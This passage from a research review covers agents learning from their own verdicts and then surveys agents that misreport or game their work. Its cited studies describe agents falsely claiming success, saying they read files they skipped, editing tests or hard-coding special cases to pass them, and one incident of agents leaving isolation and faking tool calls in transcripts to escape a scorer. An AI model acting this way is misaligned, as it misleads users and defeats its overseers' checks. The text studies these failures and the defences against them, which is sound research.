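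In the puzzles, called Knights and Knaves, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is which. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Puzzles with more people are harder, and an answer counts only if it is right about everyone.

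In the simpler method, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers counted an answer as good if a large enough share of its verdicts were "correct", and as bad if the same share were "incorrect". They discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. In the other method, the model criticised and revised its answer over several rounds. When its verdict changed from incorrect to correct, the researchers used the old and new answers as a training pair.

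For comparison, the researchers also trained the models with the true answers. All the training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Training | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts, best of four settings | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts, worst of four settings | 5.6% | 38.4% | 47.5% |
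| Own criticism and revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The 12B model reached 52.8% with criticism and revision, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers, but it already had most of that score before training. Criticism and revision produced 87% of the improvement from true answers at 12B, 72% at 4B and none at 1B (calculated from the table). These percentages slightly favor revision, because it created new and better answers to learn from, while the true answers were used only to sort the first drafts.

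The 1B model could learn, since true answers raised its score to 12.5%, but it had no way to tell which of its own answers were right. It also had few right answers to learn from. Its score of 7.8% was barely better than guessing, because tossing a coin for each person would solve 7.1% of these puzzles on average.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% on these puzzles for its verdicts to be useful, but their own results with another model family make that figure doubtful. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.3% and rose to 19.4% with either method, a small gain compared with the 30.6% it reached with true answers. The benefit also didn't keep growing above the suggested threshold. Training on simple verdicts raised the 4B model's score by 9.7 points and the 12B model's by at most 3.6.

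Puzzle difficulty also mattered. The researchers trained the 4B model in two stages, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

| Two or three people | Four or five people | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| True answers | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | True answers | 53.3% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

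Once the model had true answers to the harder puzzles, also having them for the easy ones made no difference, because its own verdicts on the easy ones were good enough. The same model can thus be above a threshold on one set of puzzles and below it on a slightly harder set, so it is misleading to give a model a single threshold.

### How a weak judge spoils its lessons

Qi and colleagues tested the judges directly on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The 1B model accepted 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The 4B model did only a little better, accepting 26 correct answers and 21 incorrect ones, and it still rejected nearly half of the correct answers.

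A rough calculation shows how this affects training. Before training, the 4B model solved 62% of puzzles with two or three people. If it judged its answers at the rates above, and each training pair combined a random accepted answer with a random rejected one, the model would learn to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one in about 28% of pairs and the reverse in about 19%. In the rest, both answers would be right or both wrong. The useful pairs outnumber the harmful ones, so on average training pushes the model toward correct answers.

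For the 1B model, which solved 21% of these puzzles, the same calculation gives about 17% useful pairs and 16% harmful ones. These almost cancel out, so more training data of the same kind wouldn't help. The true proportions will differ because the real pairs came from answers to the same puzzle. But the calculation shows why a judge has to be better than chance to be useful, and how being slightly better can be enough.

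Training also changed how the models judged answers. Afterwards, the 4B model accepted 31 of the 50 correct answers and only 9 of the incorrect ones, while the 1B model accepted 18 correct and 11 incorrect answers. A model whose verdicts are slightly useful at first may therefore judge better in the next round, which would widen the gap between the two sizes. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts took the 4B model from 31.0% to 44.1%, but most of the gain came in the first round.

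Revision has a similar problem. In one round on 100 training puzzles, the 4B model corrected 27 of its 41 wrong answers (66%) and spoiled 12 of its 59 right ones (20%), raising its accuracy from 59% to 74%. Under the flag-and-repair model, its accuracy would level off at about 76% if these rates stayed the same. For the 1B model, the researchers report that spoiled answers were nearly as common as corrected ones, especially on harder puzzles.

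Even where self-marking worked, it seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Before training, the 4B model solved 78.0% of the puzzles at least once in 32 tries. After three rounds, it solved 78.8%, although its single-try accuracy had risen by 13 points. By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the advantage of self-distillation from demonstrations persisted with up to 128 tries, probably because the demonstrations contained information the model didn't have.

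Results were also weaker when the questions were harder to check. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on a mixture of mathematics, proofs and science questions, its score rose by 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another. Many of those questions have no short answer to verify, and the researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

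### Small models that did improve

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, also trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, but reported gains at every size they tested, including 0.6B parameters. Each Qwen3 model wrote eight answers to each question and put every answer through three checks. In the first, the model guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. In the second, it looked for errors of fact or logic, and in the third, it judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times and trained only on answers that passed every time.

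| Average gain in percentage points | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Science | 4.4 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Programming | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

These gains don't rise steadily with model size. The 4B model gained more than the 8B model in two of the three subjects. Lee and Liang suggest the questions may have been too hard for the smallest model and too easy for the largest.

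The 0.6B result is weaker than it looks. The model's largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, where its score rose from 16.7% to 26.4%. Guessing would give 25%. The model may have learned only to finish its answers and choose an option, which would raise its score without making it better at science. On the other science benchmark, its score fell from 12.3% to 11.4%. On each mathematics benchmark, the gain was about one extra problem out of 30. The programming gains are also small, but guessing can't explain them.

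Model size is a poor guide to ability in this experiment. Before training, the 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on both programming benchmarks (38.6% vs. 45.1% and 32.4% vs. 37.5%). The researchers also used benchmarks with known answers to choose which saved version of each model to test, so human labels played a small part.

The way a model checks its answers mattered about as much as its size. The 4B model gained 4.9 points in mathematics when it checked only whether each answer was correct, and 8.4 when it used all three checks. In programming, training on its unfiltered answers made it worse than before training. A model that seems unable to learn from its own work may therefore do better with a stricter procedure. Likewise, the 1B Gemma model gained from simple verdicts only at the strictest of the four settings.

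Among stronger agents, too, the better model often isn't the one that improves more, as on the workplace tasks of the *Continual Learning Exam*. A threshold among weaker models therefore doesn't imply that gains keep growing as models get stronger.

### Could the threshold come from the scoring?

Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in ability between model sizes come from how a test is scored. If only a perfect answer earns credit, a model can improve steadily at every part of a task and still score close to zero until it gets almost all the parts right.

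Knights and Knaves puzzles are scored this way. Suppose a model has the same probability of identifying each person correctly, and its errors are independent. On a puzzle with seven people, it would score 0.8% if that probability were 50%, 8% if it were 70%, and 21% if it were 80%. The untrained Gemma models scored 1.0%, 10.3% and 24.4% on puzzles with six to eight people. The 12B model's score was 24 times the 1B model's, but the difference in their underlying skill may be much smaller.

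Scoring whole puzzles also distorts comparisons of how much models learn. If training raises two models' probability of getting each person right by the same five percentage points, a model that starts at 50% gains 0.7 points on seven-person puzzles, while one that starts at 80% gains 11.

A similar effect probably exaggerates the difference between the 1B and 4B models. On logic puzzles with two or three people, their best results from simple verdicts correspond to a rise in accuracy per person from about 52% to 55% for the 1B model and from 82% to 87% for the 4B model. The 1B model therefore gains three points and the 4B model five, compared with 0.6 and 9.7 points on the whole benchmark. The conversion is crude because a mistake about one person often leads to a mistake about another.

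One reply is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. A billing function that gives the wrong total for one bill in ten may be useless to a company, even if it is much better than the previous version. If small improvements at each step take an agent from rarely finishing a job to usually finishing it, that is a real change for whoever needs the job done.

Another is that scoring can't easily explain why feedback helps one model and hurts another. A stricter score can make a gain look larger or smaller, but it can't turn a gain into a loss as long as it rises whenever the underlying skill does. Training on simple verdicts lowered the 1B model's accuracy in three of four settings and raised the 4B model's in all four. On the same benchmark, SDPO did better than GRPO with one Qwen2.5 model and worse with another.

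Gradual improvement in the models could explain both results. In the flag-and-repair model, revision starts to raise accuracy once repairs outnumber breakages, which can happen as judging or repairing gradually improves. The experiments tested only three or four model sizes in each family, too few to tell a gradual change from an abrupt one.

### Harm, no gain and a smaller gain

The evidence for the three meanings of a capability threshold varies in strength. The claim that feedback harms weak models is fairly well supported when the models judge their own work. The best example is the 1B Gemma model, which got worse under a procedure that improved a larger Gemma model. But the capability level below which feedback does harm depends on the task, how strictly the model checks its answers, and how many it already gets right. Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy when it revised its answers to reading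 questions, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained accuracy when it revised its answers to math problems.

There is little evidence that reliable environment feedback harms weak models. When a sound test decides which answers to keep, an agent can't lose a correct answer by revising it. None of the same-family comparisons shows feedback from running programs making a small model worse than it was before training. SDPO did worse than GRPO at 1.5B, but that compares two training methods, not a model before and after training.

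There is less evidence that weak models gain nothing. StarChat-beta's unchanged score comes from one model on one benchmark. The 1B Gemma model gained nothing from criticising and revising its answers, but it did learn when it had the correct answers, so it would probably gain something from an environment that gave reliable feedback on which answers were right. The results of He and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrinks towards zero as a model gets worse at using what is in its prompt. If so, it is more useful to ask how much a given model gains from a given kind of feedback than to look for a threshold.

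A threshold in the third sense, below which feedback helps but another method helps more, has the most direct support. Among Qwen2.5 models, SDPO overtook GRPO somewhere between 1.5B and 7B parameters, and self-distillation from demonstrations overtook ordinary fine-tuning somewhere between 3B and 7B. Both SDPO and self-distillation rely on the model's own understanding.

Each crossing point depends on the two methods being compared. In Qwen3, SDPO was still slightly ahead of GRPO at 0.6B, and a better version of GRPO would move the crossing point to a larger model size. These comparisons were also between training methods. To find the threshold for an agent that retries with its weights fixed, researchers would need to test several sizes of one model, with the same budget for revising with feedback as for blind retries, and find the size at which revising starts to do better.

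## Wrong self-judgements and gamed signals in working agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could check whether the agent had succeeded. But someone who gives an agent a job at work often has only the agent's own report. If the report is wrong, that person may use faulty work, and an agent that learns from its own record may save a false lesson.

### How often agents misjudge their own success

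In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each fix and estimated the probability that it worked.

| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate | Chance of rating a working fix above a failed one |
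|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The low figures in the last column, where random guessing would give 50%, are a bigger problem than the inflated estimates. If a model always estimated 40 points too high, its users could subtract 40. But these models were almost as confident in their failed fixes as in their working ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not show which fixes to trust.

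The reviewing copy could read the code but not run it, because the researchers didn't want it to see test results. The experiment therefore measures self-evaluation without environment feedback, and an agent that could run tests might do better. Reading the finished fix may have made the estimates worse. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before any work had started, though the differences could be due to chance. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the model's early estimated chance of success was 45%, because it might not know the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% after it read a plausible-looking fix that had actually failed.

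Agents working on websites see the results of their actions, but they often accept misleading ones. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 519 tasks on seven websites. Each agent did every task once on the normal site and once on an altered version, which might respond slowly, return an error or show a false success message. A competent user could notice and work around each alteration. Software scored each run by the data stored on the site at the end, regardless of what the agent reported.

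| Model | Altered tasks passed | Runs declared finished that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 85% |

The Gemini and GPT agents declared almost every run finished, so the last column is nearly the same as their failure rate. The two Claude agents declared only about 65% of their runs finished, and their declarations were somewhat informative. Opus 4.7 failed 68% of the altered tasks but only 55% of the ones it declared finished. But some of its other runs may have ended because it ran out of steps or time, not because it doubted its work.

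False confirmations from the website caused more trouble than any other alteration, and agents failed 70% of the runs that included them. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, and the site displayed a success message but saved nothing. The agent stopped without checking the order's status. People coped better with the altered sites. Their first-attempt pass rate fell by 10 points on a subset of 140 tasks, while the agents' pass rates fell by 18 to 28 points on the full set.

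Wrong reports were much rarer on customer-service tasks without such alterations. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failed runs, the agent's last message told the customer that the job was done. If every successful run also ended with such a message, about 7% of these messages were false. This is lower than the 54–85% on the altered websites mainly because the customer-service agents succeeded in 82% of their runs. How often a "done" report is wrong depends at least as much on how hard the task is as on how honestly the agent reports failure.

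That honesty varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported 79%. Although the Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, it tended to use that reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Honesty also varied by type of task. Agents reported 45–48% of their failures as successes on airline and shop tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that a single set of tasks can't show that the customer's checks caused the difference.

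An agent's report can also misstate what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payment service or a collection of mathematical proofs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, although all the files would have fitted in its context. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

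Users who believed an agent's false claim of a complete review would have missed real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that made this false claim missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose large, demanding sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general.

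The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared them with records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. A report can contain many claims, so one such claim doesn't necessarily mean the job failed.

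In one conversation, a developer asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent only then found that its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. It could have found this by running the program itself.

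Agents may make such mistakes partly because they get detailed feedback on whether their code runs but little on whether it does the right thing. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent wrote code to operate a company's business software. The software rejected badly formatted requests but not poor business decisions, and the agent almost always reported success. Even clear feedback isn't always enough. In one run described in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on a machine-learning method wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the method it was trying to improve on scored 3,395. It had not compared the two before making the claim.

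### What developers report

Companies that build agents describe similar problems. Their accounts are case reports without control groups, so they are better evidence that a problem occurs than that a particular solution works.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that build web applications over many sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. Late in a project, an agent would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and "declare the job done". According to a summary of the article, agents also often marked features as complete without testing them end to end. Anthropic's engineers had the first session list the required features, more than 200 in one case, and mark them all as failing so that later sessions could see what was left to do.

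In a 2026 post, an engineer at Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where there is no test to run. To address this, the engineer divided the work among three agents. One wrote a plan, another built the application, and the third clicked through the running application and sent back a list of faults.

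The engineer compared this team with a single agent on the same one-sentence request for a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The team's games were playable. However, the team's run cost more than 20 times as much, and the team had a planner as well as an evaluator, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

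The evaluator was also lenient at first. It would find a real fault, judge it unimportant and approve the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He did this several times before its grading seemed reasonable. Nobody labelled individual programs while the agents worked, but the evaluator's standards came partly from the engineer's judgements.

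According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in the file reviews, they still falsely claimed to have finished or didn't mention what they had left undone. The training may still have helped, since the rate without it is unknown. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

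### How an agent games a signal

An agent that games its signal changes the result others will read, rather than misreading it as an overconfident agent does. Gaming starts when someone replaces a hard-to-measure goal, such as code that produces correct bills, with a score that is easier to measure, such as the number of tests passed. As long as fixing the code is the easiest way to pass another test, the score and the bills improve together. But if the agent can't find the fault, or the test itself is wrong, adding a special case for the tested bill may be easier, and then only the score improves. The agent doesn't have to intend any deception. It only has to keep whatever changes raise the score.

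To detect gaming, researchers need a second measure that the agent isn't trying to raise. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used human markers. Over five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays while another, the judge, scored them and suggested improvements. The judge's scores rose well above those of the human markers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A third copy, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a model as a judge.

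With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also tended to rise. This kind of gaming has continued in training. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a model learning to simulate how an environment responds to an agent's actions began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its score from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

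In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming in programming without human markers. They changed the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They told agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any faulty test. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats.

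When the researchers changed one expected result per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks taken from SWE-bench but on only 2.9% of shorter contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote special cases. A few methods were more elaborate, such as counting how often a test had called the function and returning a different answer to the same input the second time, or returning an object that the program would treat as equal to anything.

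Letting agents retry made cheating more common. Agents got either one submission or up to ten, with feedback on the failed tests after each. Averaged over the models, the extra submissions raised the pass rate on the normal software tasks from 80% to 83%, but they also raised the cheating rate on tasks with two contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Feedback that helps an agent fix its work can therefore also push it to cheat when no honest fix is available.

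Smyth and colleagues summarise a more serious incident from 2026, as described by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agents that should have been running in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test called ExploitGym. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, which might expose them, and tried out ways of tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

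### Whether capability reduces the problem

More capable agents finish more of their work, so they have fewer failures to misreport. In the file reviews, Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs, compared with 25% for Claude Sonnet 5, and gave misleading reports in 40% of all its runs, compared with 62%. But when agents left files unread, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on whether they disclosed it, in either the Claude or the GPT family.

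The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, the models that did best on the original tasks generally cheated more, but within the Claude family, the newer and more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. How companies train their models may matter more here than how capable the models are. All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier.

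Cheating is harder to detect in complex work, which is the kind of work people give to stronger agents. Zhong and colleagues had other models monitor for cheating, and these caught 86–89% of it on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the software tasks. This comparison is between easy and hard tasks rather than weak and strong agents, so it is only indirect evidence that cheating is harder to detect in more capable agents, and stronger models can also be better monitors.

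### Research with and without a measurable signal

Two results from August 2026 suggest that an agent's performance depends a lot on having something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

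One explanation is that an agent that receives a score doesn't need to judge ideas well in advance. It can try many and keep those that work, much as blind retries with a sound check can succeed without diagnosing what went wrong. An agent that has to choose between two proposals without testing them can't do this.

The comparison is loose, however, because the agents in the first study produced research, while the models in the second judged other people's. The first study also measured success by the reduction in failures, and the second by agreement with experts, who can be wrong. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move the 60% by about ten points in either direction. In a cleaner test, one model would predict which of two methods will work and then run both.

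Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a larger study, *Beyond Final Scores*, which gave seven models 36 research tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a machine-learning model. An automatic checker scored each version. The agents made steady progress, but only three of the 252 best solutions, one per model per task, counted as new approaches. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques. The tasks rewarded higher scores rather than originality, so the agents had little reason to try something new.

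The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers and ranks feedback signals by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. It observes that demonstrated improvements follow the same order. This is a pattern in published work, not a controlled result, and researchers may find it easier to demonstrate improvement where they can measure it.

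### Hidden tests and permission to stop

An agent can't write a special case for a test it has never seen. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents solved fewer of the normal tasks because they lost useful feedback. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they did as well as before on the normal tasks. This prevented them from editing the tests, which was the Claude models' main way of cheating, but they could still write special cases.

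Mixing visible and hidden tests should keep some of the benefits of each. Even hidden tests can leak if the agent gets a detailed score after every submission, as happened in the fluid-flow task in *EdgeBench*. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises developers to have the agent write a test that reproduces the bug, confirm that the test fails, and lock it before the agent starts the repair. This at least prevents the agent from changing the test to fit its solution.

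Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect on the contest problems. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of them when told only to implement the function and leave the tests alone, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test.

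### Separate evaluators

A second model can judge the work, but it may miss the same errors or accept the first model's confident report. Advani asked five models to identify customer-service runs in which the agent had falsely reported success. Even with the full task specification, none did much better than chance. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done.

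A much simpler program, trained on the wording of past runs with known outcomes, did better than the best judge model. If people had checked the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would have found 72% of the false successes with the program and 13% with the judge model. Half of the runs the program flagged would have been false alarms. The program also needs examples with known outcomes for each kind of work, since its accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse.

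Judges do better when they have to compare each claim with the log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of typical reporting errors and had it look for evidence for each claim in the log. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. This method checks whether the report matches the log, so it would miss faulty work that the agent described accurately, and an agent could defeat it by faking its log.

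Asking the evaluator to look for faults can also help. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to find bugs before estimating whether a fix worked, the share of failed fixes that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a reviewer that was asked only whether a fix was correct gave a failed fix an 85% chance. A reviewer told to look for problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new data, and gave the same fix 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad fixes about equally, so the model became less confident but no better at telling them apart.

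An evaluator's scores can also depend on what it sees. In the essay experiment, the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. VentureBeat describes a simpler use of a separate model in a Claude Code command. The user sets a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and a smaller model decides whether the agent has met it. This stops the working agent from deciding for itself that the job is done, but the result still depends on how well the condition captures what the user wants.

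An evaluator can be useful for training even if it makes many mistakes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models*, used a model with 34 billion parameters to choose training examples for one with 6 billion. In a check of 100 runs, 15 of the 50 that the larger model passed were failures. The smaller model, trained only on the top-scoring 10% of runs, answered 47.5% of 95 new questions correctly, compared with 18.9% for an untrained agent built on the same model.

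People don't reliably catch agents' mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent on tasks that contained a hidden defect. In 43 cases, they missed the defect and rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those cases. Seeing broader test results for their first round of work didn't make their confidence more accurate in the second.

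### Rollback

Agents that save each version of their work can return to an earlier one if a change makes things worse. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from Li and colleagues, who told agents to save their work after every round. For six of the seven models, the final score averaged 93–99% of the best score reached during the run. For the seventh, it averaged about 80%. Automatically submitting the best version would have recovered that loss, though the researchers didn't test this.

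Rollback can also help when quality is a matter of taste. The Anthropic engineer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one, even though the evaluator's scores had generally risen. In such cases, a person has to choose the version, because the highest-scoring one would often be the last. Choosing by score would also keep a gamed solution, such as the table of hidden answers in *EdgeBench*.
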